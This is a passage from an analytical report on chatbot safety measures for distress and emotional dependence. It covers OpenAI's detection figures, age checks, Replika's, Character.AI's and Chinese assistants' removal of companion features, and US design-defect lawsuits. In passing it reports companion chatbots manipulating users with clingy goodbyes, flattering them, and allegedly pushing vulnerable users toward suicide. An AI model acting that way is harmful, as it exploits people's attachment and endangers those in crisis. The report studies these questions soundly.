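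The automated scores probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its new tests of emotional reliance and mental health around cases that its existing models handled poorly. A model that was no better overall, but made different mistakes, would also score higher on such a test. The gains on two older self-harm tests were real but smaller, from 0.87 to 0.93 and from 0.81 to 0.89. None of these figures measures whether fewer people came to harm.

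False alarms are unavoidable when a problem is this rare. Suppose that 1,500 in every million users show signs of suicidal planning, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would find 1,350 people at risk and flag almost 10,000 others, so about one alarm in eight would be genuine. False alarms also affect estimates of how common distress is. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 would produce an estimate of 0.1% even if nobody was in danger. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for rare diseases and warns that its figures may change substantially.

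A false alarm matters less if its only consequence is a gentler reply. A novelist writing a suicide scene might find the caution irritating, but would lose far less than if the chatbot closed the account or called the police. The October update also seems to have made the chatbot little worse for ordinary use, with accuracy on a test of difficult factual questions falling from 46% to 44%.

Emotional reliance is harder to treat as an exception, because the worrying behaviour resembles what a companion app sells. OpenAI published a model reply to a user who prefers talking to AI over real people. The chatbot says it is glad the user enjoys their conversations, but it wants to add to what people provide, not replace it. An office assistant can say this without changing what it offers, but a simulated partner that said it every evening would be a different product. The reply ends by asking what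 makes talking to the chatbot easier than talking to people, which invites the user to continue the conversation.

### Failures in long conversations

The users most at risk may also be those who have the longest conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* listed long conversations as an area where the company was working to strengthen its safeguards. The American Psychiatric Association says some evidence links extended chats to more adverse events, probably because the safeguards weaken as the discussion goes on. One plausible reason is that a model bases each reply on the earlier text, so after hours of talk about a conspiracy, its next reply can be more likely to accept the conspiracy as true.

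In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations it had chosen as likely to cause failures. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) later reported that new training had improved safe replies by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, which suggests that the problem had not been close to solved.

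A model that is already right 95% of the time can't improve by 50%. Even if OpenAI meant a relative gain, the earlier score on the May test can't have been above about 67%. That test used conversations in which the danger became clear only gradually, and it evidently exposed failures that the October test had missed. OpenAI did not give the starting scores, so readers can't tell how many failures remain.

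The May update also deals with danger that builds over several conversations. Someone might mention despair on Monday and ask an innocent-looking question about medicines on Thursday. A separate model now writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious concerns. In OpenAI's tests spanning several conversations, safe replies improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for threats to others.

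Testers showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. The measure therefore seems to address acute danger without making the product less appealing, though it requires the company to keep notes on people's worst moments. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes. The May update covers suicide, self-harm and violence, but not dependence that develops slowly.

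### Parental controls and age checks

Parental controls let an adult link their account to a child's, then switch off features, set hours of use or receive alerts. Their effect depends on how many families set them up, how much of the child's chatbot use takes place on the linked account, and how far the controls reduce harm there. If those figures were 30%, 70% and 50%, for example, harm across all children would fall by 10.5%. Controls that prevented all harm on linked accounts would raise the reduction only to 21%, because most chatbot use would still take place on accounts without controls.

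The parents who set up controls are probably the ones who already pay attention. A 15-year-old who talks to an invented character every night may have parents who have never heard of the app, or she may be able to open a second account in a minute. An alert to a parent can also do harm if the child is afraid of that parent. Axios reports that OpenAI planned to let people add trusted contacts, which could help here if the child can choose someone else.

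A protective default reaches more children than a control that parents have to find. TikTok, for example, applied its 60-minute limit to teenagers unless they opted out. But a company can protect minors by default only if it knows which users are minors, and many children will enter a false date of birth. It therefore needs age assurance, any method of estimating or verifying a user's age, such as checking an identity document, analysing a face or inferring age from how someone uses the product.

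Like other classifiers, an age estimator trades one kind of error against the other. Suppose that a system's estimates are correct on average but vary around a person's true age with a standard deviation of three years. A company could treat anyone who appears to be at least 18 as an adult, or it could add a safety margin and require an apparent age of 21. If the errors follow a bell curve, these are the shares of people who get the adult version:

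| True age | Threshold of 18 | Threshold of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25% | 5% |
| 20 | 75% | 37% |
| 25 | 99% | 91% |

The margin keeps out most of the 16-year-olds who would otherwise get through, but it also wrongly shuts out nearly two-thirds of 20-year-olds. As with the biologists' false refusals, an average error rate would hide this, because almost all the mistakes affect people close to the threshold.

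Small error rates also affect millions of people at ChatGPT's scale. Suppose, for simplicity, that 900 million of its weekly users are adults and 100 million are minors. If the system misjudges 1% of adults, 9 million adults get the children's version, and if it misjudges 5%, 45 million do. If it also mistakes 10% of minors for adults, 10 million minors get the adult version. With the 5% and 10% error rates, the children's version would have 135 million users, a third of them adults.

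Adults who are wrongly restricted can usually correct the mistake by showing an identity document, but some don't have one and others won't give it to a company that also stores their private conversations. If a fifth of the 45 million never showed one, 9 million adults would remain restricted. Someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes might never notice, but someone who has confided in a romantic companion for a year would lose the product's core feature, and might be especially reluctant to give a passport to the company that stores those chats.

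An age check can also increase the risk to the children it misses. Once a company believes that everyone on the adult version is over 18, it may allow franker or more romantic conversation there, and those 10 million children would be exposed to it. The risk grows with the difference between the two versions. A complete ban for minors, such as Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat, relies heavily on the same imperfect check.

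### How the measures compare

The measures with the least effect on the product also have the weakest evidence of any benefit:

| Measure | Best available evidence | Cost to the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder that the chatbot isn't human | No effect on persuasion or warmth in a trial of 1,500 people; untested on distress in attached users | Very low for most people, possibly painful for some |
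| Break reminder that users can dismiss | Mixed results in gambling; an alleged 1.4% fall in time on TikTok | Very low |
| Enforced break or daily limit | Longer pauses among gamblers, with little lasting effect; a small fall in loneliness after two weeks without AI | High for heavy users |
| Distress detection | 39 to 52% fewer poor replies to hard cases, according to clinicians | Low in a general assistant, higher in a companion |
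| Parental controls | Depends on take-up and on how much use happens elsewhere | None for adults |
| Age checks | Depends on error rates in both directions | None for adults the system recognises, high for some it misjudges |

Distress detection has the best evidence, because OpenAI measured the effect of its changes and asked outside clinicians to grade some of the results, but it published scores for replies, not outcomes for people. For break reminders, OpenAI has published a description of the pop-up. TikTok publicised how many people used its tools, while the figure for time spent came from a lawsuit.

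Regulators may eventually require more disclosure. California will require annual reports from July 2027, while New York's law requires none, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report*, a study for Virginia's legislature, recommends mandatory transparency to provide evidence for future laws. Companies that already run A/B tests on new models don't need to wait for a law. OpenAI could withhold the break reminder from a random tenth of its users for three months, then publish how long both groups chatted, how late at night they stopped, and how they said they were feeling.

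## What happens when the feature is removed

Some companies have gone further than reminders and limits and removed a core feature, usually under pressure from a regulator. Replika did so in February 2023, Character.AI in November 2025 (for minors only), and three of China's largest AI assistants in the summer of 2026.

Removing the feature can shift the risk to other products. It can also cause withdrawal harm, the harm people suffer when they lose a feature they have come to rely on.

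### Replika and the end of erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that the app let minors see sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks, but it also removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning, as De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) recount in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. Companions that had flirted back would now reply "let's change the subject". Erotic role-play had been part of a paid subscription, which cost about $20 a month or $300 for life. Roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion.

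De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Because people were posting about four times as much overall, the share of negative posts is more informative. It rose by about 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022. The negativity lasted for most of February, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Sadness was the most common emotion, though not significantly more common than anger or fear.

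The researchers describe these reactions as mourning and worse mental health, but they measured only the tone of posts. Upset users are more likely to post than users who don't mind the change, and some who posted in February had probably not posted in January. The study is good evidence that the change distressed many people, but it can't show how the average user felt.

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the distress to a loss of identity. They argue that users felt a colder stranger had replaced their original companion. The researchers expected customers to value the changed product less, and treated anger and talk of refunds as signs of this. Even people on the free version, who had never had erotic role-play, complained that their companions' personalities had changed. Removing one feature from a companion may therefore make its other features less valuable to users, whereas removing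 a phone's headphone socket probably would not.

In a separate survey, 120 Replika users rated how much they would mourn various things if they lost them forever. On a 100-point scale, their Replika scored 64, a pet 75 and their favourite brand 47. The researchers recruited the participants through Replika's official channels with help from its chief executive, so they were probably more devoted than most users.

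On 24 March, seven weeks after the change, Replika let anyone who had joined before 1 February restore their old companion, including erotic role-play. The study doesn't report how many subscribers had cancelled. The reversal suggests that the company feared losing those customers, though concern for their distress could also explain it.

The removal was also much broader than the regulator's complaint, which concerned Italians and especially minors. Adults elsewhere lost the feature even though nobody had claimed it harmed them. A reliable age check could have protected minors without changing those adults' companions, so the dispute doesn't show that erotic role-play for adults involves a core-value conflict.

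### Character.AI and the ban for minors

Character.AI gave its users more warning. On 29 October 2025, under pressure after a 14-year-old user's suicide, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. According to Fortune (2025), it limited minors to two hours of chat a day in the meantime and planned to lower the limit in steps. It also promised them other ways to use its characters, such as making videos and stories. The Kentucky Attorney General stresses in a complaint that the change was not a complete ban.

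Some young users thought the measure was too broad. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, quotes one account saying that many teenagers use these apps for comfort and creativity, "not mainly for sexual content". Another suggested sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material. The restriction removed a way of coping for teenagers who had used a character to get through difficult times, and users asked for time to adjust and for alternatives. These views come from people who cared enough to comment, but they show that people can support protecting minors and still be angry about a sudden ban.

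The easiest way around the ban was to stay on Character.AI under a false age. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the site, notes that its weak enforcement makes it easy to sign up with one. A year after the ban, 2.1 million of the company's 21 million US accounts still belonged to registered minors, according to Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026). Minors who had given an adult's date of birth would be among the other 19 million, so the number of registered minors can't show how many teenagers stopped chatting.

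### Did safety sink the company?

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than a year after the ban. The timing alone does not show that a companion company cannot survive serious safety measures.

The company's finances suggest otherwise. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that 404 Media took from a court declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams. The 2026 averages below are calculated from his totals for January to August:

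| Monthly figure | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Computing, 2026 average | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, 2026 average | 2.5 |
| Subscription revenue, best month | 2.8 |
| Revenue from all sources, best month | 5.3 |
| Loss in August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

In 2024, a year before the ban, Character.AI spent more than twice as much on computing each month as it ever earned in a month. Even if its revenue had matched its best month throughout 2025, it would have lost $4.7 million a month before paying any staff.

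Minors held about 10% of US accounts. If they had also brought in 10% of revenue, losing that revenue would have cost the company at most $530,000 a month, about 6% of its loss in August 2026. They may have brought in more, because some teenagers reportedly used the site for up to seven hours a day and the company had begun showing advertisements in the app in mid-2025. But even if they had brought in 40%, losing it would explain only about a quarter of the August loss. The company also spent less on computing when teenagers chatted less.

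Legal and regulatory costs contributed to Character.ai's bankruptcy, according to the company's filing. Families sued over harm that they said the chatbots had already done, so stronger safety measures earlier might have reduced those costs. But Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that by the company's own account its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems.

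The lawsuits may still have affected the timing. A company that loses money every month depends on investors, who may be reluctant to fund it if its liabilities are unknown. Bot Mutiny reports Koebler's argument that the larger AI companies have similar costs but can keep raising money or subsidise their chatbots with advertising revenue.

Customers also had reasons to leave that were unrelated to safety. To save money, Character.AI stopped developing its own large models and adapted cheaper ones that anyone can download. 404 Media found hundreds of posts calling the product useless, and several forums devoted to finding alternatives or resisting the changes. The business was already failing, and the ban can at most have sped that up slightly.

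### Who gets the conversations

When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, it warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind down the platform if nobody made a suitable offer. Adults would then have lost their characters too.

A buyer appeared, but state attorneys general objected to the terms. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone acquiring Character.ai and its users' data. According to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026), the standard contract the company then filed for bidders contained none of these conditions and left the price and the list of assets blank.

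The company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm incorporated one day earlier, to make the opening bid of $10 million. The company tried to keep the firm's backer secret, but the judge insisted on disclosure. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, names the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Hong reports that the proposed agreement neither required the buyer to keep existing privacy protections nor limited how it could use or resell the data.

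By late November, 42 attorneys general had objected. They asked the court to reject the terms or at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information. They also argued that the platform could not be sold without the safeguards state law requires of companion chatbots. According to North Carolina's attorney general, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), the court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data.

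Character.ai announced the result of its bankruptcy auction on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023.

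Character.AI says this is not a sale to a data buyer. Adults' chats will move with the platform so users can continue with the same characters, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not transfer.

Excluding those accounts gives the states part of what they wanted. It doesn't protect minors who registered as adults, and the states also object to selling chats that today's adults wrote as children. Registered minors, who had already lost open-ended chat, will presumably lose whatever they still had on the site. The court has not yet approved the sale and will hold a hearing on 7 and 8 December 2026. The company expects to complete the sale around the end of that month.

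### China's assistants drop their personas

In China, the removal affected adults as well as children. Users of general assistants had been creating personas, which are chatbots with a chosen character, history and voice. Some imitated celebrities or video-game characters, and others imitated a former partner or a dead relative. Before a national rule against fostering emotional dependence took effect on 15 July 2026, the biggest companies decided to remove these personas and keep the ordinary assistant unchanged.

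Tencent shut down the personas in Yuanbao on 30 June. ByteDance and Alibaba did the same in Doubao and Qwen on 15 July, about ten days after announcing the shutdowns, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. In March, Doubao had about 345 million monthly users and Qwen 166 million, though only some of them had made a persona.

Sixth Tone interviewed two women with very different experiences for *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate, had talked for two years to a persona based on a video-game character, at one point for more than five hours a day. She said it had pulled her out of self-doubt. She accepted that the company had to obey the rules, but not the blunt way it ended something she had invested so much in.

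The other woman, Chen, had modelled a persona on her ex-boyfriend, using recordings of his voice, and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She became addicted to it, which kept her attached to the past, and she came to value the persona more than her memories of the real man. She was the kind of user the rule was meant to help. But when the persona disappeared, she was grief-stricken. She tried to move it to another ByteDance app and then paid for a new version on a different platform, but neither felt the same. She said she would pay to have the original back.

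Other users deleted the apps in protest or uploaded their old chats elsewhere to revive a partner, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). Just Security also describes relief among parents whose young children had been using companions heavily.

Doubao gave users until 15 October to transfer their personas to Maoxiang, ByteDance's dedicated companion app, before it permanently deleted them. So a rule against emotional dependence led ByteDance to send attached users from a general assistant to an app built around such relationships. The move could still make them safer, because Chinese media reported that Maoxiang has its own content review and anti-addiction system. But Maoxiang's privacy policy says only that the app "may" verify ages, and its restricted mode for minors is generally off unless users turn it on. That mode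 leaves only three teacher characters and a homework helper.

Smaller companion apps kept running, and Just Security warns that users may move to them. Nobody has published a count of those who did.

Removing the personas probably did the companies little commercial harm, because most people use Doubao and Qwen as assistants. People like Li and Chen used them mainly for the personas, but ByteDance could keep some of those people as customers through Maoxiang. The same step would have ended the business of a company that sells only companionship.

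| | Replika | Character.AI | Chinese assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was removed | Erotic role-play, for everyone | Open-ended chat, for under-18s | User-made personas, for everyone |
| Notice | None | 27 days, with a daily limit | About ten days for Doubao and Qwen |
| What users got instead | Their old companion after seven weeks, if they had joined early enough | Videos, stories and streams | Transfer to Maoxiang, for Doubao's users |
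| Effect on the business | Angry customers and a partial reversal | Probably a small part of its losses | Probably slight |

### When users take the risk elsewhere

A simple calculation shows when removing a feature reduces harm. Let *H* be the harm that the feature does to an average user in a year. When the feature disappears, a share *d* of users move to a substitute that does *r* times as much harm, and the loss itself does a one-off harm *W*. In the first year, removal then reduces harm per user by

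*H* × (1 − *d* × *r*) − *W*

As a hypothetical example, if *H* is 10, half of users move to an equally harmful substitute and *W* is 2, removal reduces harm by 3. If the substitute is twice as harmful, the people who move lose as much as the others gain, and removal leaves users worse off by 2.

*W* matters mainly in the first year, and it is zero for people who never had the feature. Removing the feature can therefore be worthwhile even if it causes a month of grief, as long as the removal protects many future users and the substitute isn't too dangerous.

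A well-known example of a dangerous substitute comes from medicine. OxyContin is an opioid painkiller that releases its dose slowly, but people could get the whole dose at once by crushing the tablets and snorting or injecting the powder. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced these tablets with ones that were hard to crush and turned to gel in water. The change was a separable mitigation for patients who swallowed the tablets as directed, because the drug worked as before, but it removed the feature that people who crushed them wanted.

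Cicero, Ellis and Surratt (2012), in *Effect of Abuse-Deterrent Formulation of OxyContin*, surveyed people entering treatment for opioid dependence in the United States. The share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 35.6% before an abuse-deterrent tablet replaced the original to 12.8% less than two years later. But of 103 people the researchers questioned in more detail, 66% had switched to another opioid, most often heroin, and 24% had found a way to defeat the new tablet's deterrent.

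*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. Heroin deaths rose faster in the first group, and the paper estimated that the new tablet could explain up to 80% of the threefold national rise in heroin deaths after 2010. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) found that each prescription opioid death the new tablet prevented was replaced by a heroin death, so *d* × *r* in the formula was about 1 for deaths. Both estimates assume that nothing else raised heroin deaths in the same places at the same time, but the supply of heroin was also changing.

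The comparison with chatbots mainly shows what to measure. A regulator who had looked only at OxyContin would have seen a great success. Similarly, the number of personas Doubao deleted doesn't show how many people stopped depending on one.

Losing a chatbot companion, however, doesn't cause the physical withdrawal that makes people desperate for another opioid. The substitutes also vary more. Heroin was clearly more dangerous than a tablet with a known dose, whereas a displaced chatbot user might move to an app with better safeguards, to one with none, or to a model running on their own computer that no company can monitor. Some may call a friend instead. If most users move to safer products, removal can reduce harm even if few give up chatbots.

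### Notice, saved chats and gradual change

A company that decides to remove a feature can still choose how. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on which choices matter. It covers 30 changes on 19 platforms that disrupted people's relationships with an AI, including Character.AI's ban and OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o in August 2025. It compares the language of Reddit posts before and after each change, using other forums to account for general trends.

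Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief rose immediately after the changes. On several measures, the rise tended to be larger when the change cut off more of the relationship and when the company gave users less help with the transition, such as data downloads or temporary access to the old version.

The study probably overstates how badly a typical change goes. Do and colleagues included a change only if there was already evidence that users had reacted badly, except where users lost their companion completely. The link with poor support is also a correlation across 30 events, and companies that offer no help may differ in other ways, such as having less money or less time.

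Advance notice has some experimental support. Do and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who were warned that an immersive interaction with an AI would end felt less loss than those whose interaction stopped suddenly. The warning helped most among people who were more attached. Losing an interaction in an experiment is a much smaller loss than losing a companion of two years, so the result doesn't show whether ten days' notice is enough. Notice at least gives people a chance to say goodbye, which Replika's users never had.

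There is less evidence for gradual change. Character.AI applied its shrinking daily limit to all minors, so no comparison group lost open-ended chat overnight. A taper may give someone time to find other support, but it may also remind them every day for a month that the end is coming. In the nicotine trial described earlier, cutting nicotine in monthly steps achieved less over 20 weeks than cutting it at once, which is a reason not to assume that slower is better.

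Character.AI lets people save their chats. Chen Yu, a researcher at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that platforms should also offer ways to mourn and to move characters elsewhere. But Doubao and Maoxiang run on separate servers, and users suspected that their transferred characters would not behave like the ones they knew. They might be right, because Kirk and colleagues' experiment with warm and cold chatbots found that the model's manner affected attachment much more than its memory did. Saved chats preserve the old messages but not the model that wrote them.

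Letting users export their data can also work against the purpose of removing a feature. Do and colleagues cite a study of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down, many of whom tried to rebuild their companion on another platform. If a company removes a feature because it makes people dependent, a complete record of the relationship makes it easier for them to continue it elsewhere, perhaps with fewer safeguards. This problem does not arise when the companion was harmless and the app is closing only because the company is going out of business.

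Another option is to close the feature to newcomers and let existing users keep it. Replika ended up doing something like this when it restored the old companions only to people who had joined before February 2023. After that, no one had to give up a feature they had already used. But the feature stays available to the people most attached to it. That may be acceptable for adults who understand the risk, but it would have been a poor answer to the Italian regulator, which was concerned about minors already using the app.

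## Design-defect lawsuits and the test of a safer alternative

Replika, Character.AI and the Chinese companies each chose what to remove from their products. In an American product liability suit, the injured person usually has to say what the company should have sold instead. A judge or jury then decides whether that version would have been safer and still worth having. Courts applied this test to vans, vests and swimming pools long before chatbots existed.

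### What makes a design defective

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's plan, such as a missing bolt. A design defect is a flaw in the plan itself, so every copy of the product has it. If a chatbot flatters people because of how its maker trained it, any defect is a design defect.

Courts use two main tests for design defects, which Open Casebook's *Products Liability* traces to different branches of law. Under the consumer-expectations test, which comes from warranty law, a design is defective if the product was more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, which comes from negligence law, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Some courts make little use of the consumer-expectations test. Under New Jersey Courts' *Design Defect* (1999), a set of model jury instructions, judges should use it only in rare cases where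 the defect is obvious.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes "Restatements" of the law that courts may adopt. In 1997 it approved the Restatement (Third) of Torts on product liability. Under section 2(b), a design is defective when the maker could have reduced or avoided foreseeable risks "by the adoption of a reasonable alternative design" (quoted in Purvis, 2014, *Alternative approaches to alternative design*) and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. A reasonable alternative design is a safer one that the maker could have used without unduly reducing the product's usefulness or raising its cost.

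A safety measure that leaves the product's core value intact, such as a classifier that stops a voice model from imitating its user, is close to an ideal alternative design. But if the harm and the value come from the same property, the plaintiff may have no alternative to offer. A company can therefore use a true conflict between safety and the product's core value as a defence, even when the harm is serious.

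Henderson and Twerski drafted the requirement. In *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, they defend it as the majority position among American courts and say it applies to most but not all design cases. Critics object that it turns a useful kind of evidence into something every plaintiff must produce, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*. Many of the suits against OpenAI are in California, where the law is more favorable to plaintiffs. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* in 1978, once a plaintiff there shows that a design caused their injury, the company can be required to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

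The Restatement also has a comment on "manifestly unreasonable" designs, which are very dangerous and have little use. Its example is a realistic toy gun that fires hard pellets. A water pistol would be safer, but it wouldn't satisfy buyers who want hard pellets for their realism. This is a core-value conflict, because the feature buyers value is the one that injures children. Under the comment, a court could hold the maker liable even without an alternative design. *Categorical Liability for Manifestly Unreasonable Designs* argues for removing this exception. The usual objection to the exception is that a jury could in effect ban a whole category of product, which is a decision for a legislature.

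### Older cases about a van, a vest and a pool

The Fourth Circuit's *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk, A.G.* (1974) concerned a Volkswagen microbus that hit a telephone pole at about 40 miles an hour. Terri Dreisonstok, sitting next to the driver, badly injured her ankle and thigh bone. The microbus's front seats were very close to its nose, which left more room for passengers or cargo in a cheap, easily manoeuvred van but little space to absorb a crash. The trial judge found the design negligent after Dreisonstok's experts compared it with a 1966 Ford car.

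The appeals court reversed that decision. It assumed that a manufacturer must guard against unreasonable risks in a crash, but held that reasonableness depends on the type of vehicle. A convertible can't protect people in a rollover as well as a sedan can, so a court should compare it with other convertibles. The short front of the microbus was its "unique feature" and was obvious to anyone. Dreisonstok's experts had not shown a practical way to make such a van safer, and she did not rebut Volkswagen's evidence that its van had at least as much crash space as similar vehicles. The court also doubted that the design had made her injuries worse, because she wore no seat belt and the crash would have hurt her severely in any vehicle.

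The maker of a companion app could use this case to argue that a court should compare its product with other companions rather than with a brisk office assistant. That comparison won't always favour the company. In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, five companion apps sent clingy replies when users said goodbye, but Flourish did not, so a plaintiff could point to a product of the same type without the manipulation. Someone harmed by the April 2025 update to GPT-4o could compare it with the version that OpenAI restored a few days later. The case would help a company more if the complaint were about affection itself and every rival was just as affectionate. Even then, the risk would be less obvious than it is in a van, because a passenger can see how close her knees are to the front but a new user can't tell how attached they will be in six months.

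The visibility of a product's limits also mattered in the Eighth Circuit's *Linegar v. Armour of America, Inc.* (1990). Jimmy Linegar, a Missouri state trooper, was wearing a bullet-resistant vest when a driver shot him during a traffic check. The vest stopped all five bullets that hit it, but its front and back panels did not meet at the sides, and a bullet that entered about three inches below his armpit killed him. A jury awarded his family $1.5 million. The appeals court overturned the award, reasoning that no wearer would expect the vest to stop bullets in places it obviously didn't cover.

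The open sides made the vest cooler, cheaper and easier to move in, so officers were more likely to wear it. One trooper testified that he still wore his open-sided vest in summer even though the highway patrol had issued him a wrap-around one. "A manufacturer is not obliged to market only one version of a product," the court wrote, and the patrol had chosen this version knowing that it left the wearer's sides exposed.

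The ruling would favour a company that offers several versions of a chatbot and lets informed adults choose, as OpenAI does with its warmth setting. It also supports the argument about displacement, because a companion too cold for anyone to use protects people no better than a vest left in a locker. The ruling is less helpful to a company that sells flattery, because people in experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described a flattering chatbot as objective and so had not noticed the flattery. The ruling also concerned a vest that failed to stop a bullet, whereas some plaintiffs say that a chatbot's own words pushed a person towards suicide.

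The most demanding of these rulings for manufacturers was the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *O'Brien v. Muskin Corp.* (1983). Gary O'Brien, 23, dived into an above-ground pool with about three and a half feet of water. His hands slid apart on the vinyl bottom and he hit his head. A sticker on the pool said "DO NOT DIVE" in half-inch letters. O'Brien's expert testified that wet vinyl was more than twice as slippery as the latex in in-ground pools, but knew of no above-ground pool with a different lining. The manufacturer's expert replied that slipperiness could protect divers by letting their arms glide. The trial judge let the jury consider only the warning. The jury put 85% of the fault on O'Brien, so he received nothing.

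The Supreme Court ordered a new trial that would include the design claim, and said O'Brien did not have to prove that a safer design existed. A jury could weigh the pool's usefulness against the likelihood and seriousness of injury, along with factors such as whether users could avoid the danger by taking care. It could find the pool defective even if nobody knew how to make a safer one. The court added that a luxury deserves less leeway than a product that fills a critical need. One judge would have cleared any product that had an adequate warning and no known safer alternative. The majority answered that a manufacturer could then escape liability by adding a warning label, however many people its product hurt.

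By this reasoning, a companion app could be defective even if it could not offer affection without creating dependence, and a notice that the character isn't real would not by itself defeat the claim. The outcome would depend largely on whether jurors saw companionship as a luxury, like a backyard pool, or as more like a treatment for loneliness. But few courts would accept this reasoning today. In 1987 New Jersey's legislature gave manufacturers a defence in most cases where no practical safer design existed. The Restatement's comments also list above-ground pools, alcohol and firearms among the products for which plaintiffs must prove a defect under the ordinary rules.

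### Whether a chatbot is a product and its output is speech

A court has to decide whether product liability law applies to chatbots before it can compare one with a safer alternative. Megan Garcia raised that question in October 2024, when she sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI character.

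Garcia objected, among other things, to the lack of a reliable age check, the sexual content that minors could access, and characters that presented themselves as real people. The safer alternative was in effect an app that checked ages, filtered what children saw, and made its characters less humanlike. The company replied that it sold a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment protected the characters' words as speech.

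In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, let most of the case continue. She treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expression within it. She also said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the model's output was speech, which left the question open. Her order doesn't bind other courts. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, before any jury had decided whether a different design would have saved her son.

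Conway's distinction between an app and its expression is easy to apply to an age check, which changes who can use the app but not its responses. It is hard to apply to warmth, because training a model to be less affectionate is a design decision that affects only the model's responses. The speech defence is therefore likely to be strongest against changes to a companion's core feature and weakest against measures that can be separated from that feature.

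### Raine and the private suits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They wanted ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when someone discussed methods of self-harm, and to refuse questions about those methods even when users tried to persuade it to answer. They also asked for age checks, parental controls and warnings about dependence.

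According to the complaint, OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. If a jury accepts that, part of the alternative design already existed, and the company only had to make the flags trigger a response. Most users would barely notice such a change, although a novelist writing about suicide might. The Raines also criticize GPT-4o's agreeable and humanlike manner, and changing that would come closer to conflicting with the product's core value.

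OpenAI denied causing the death in a November 2025 response. It said that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot directed him to help more than 100 times, and that he broke the company's terms by getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Both sides' counts could be right, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then continue the conversation.

OpenAI has since introduced some of what the Raines asked for, including parental controls. That makes it harder to argue that these measures were impractical, though the company could say it knew less in early 2025. Many American courts don't let a plaintiff use later improvements to prove a defect, because that might discourage companies from making them. California allows it in strict liability cases, where the plaintiff has to prove that the product was defective but not that its maker was careless.

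Dozens of private suits against OpenAI have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, had filed about a dozen with other lawyers before it brought four more on 14 October 2026. One of the new suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib (Tech Justice Law, 2026). California's courts have combined many of the earlier cases into one coordinated proceeding. None of the private cases appears to have produced a verdict by mid-October.

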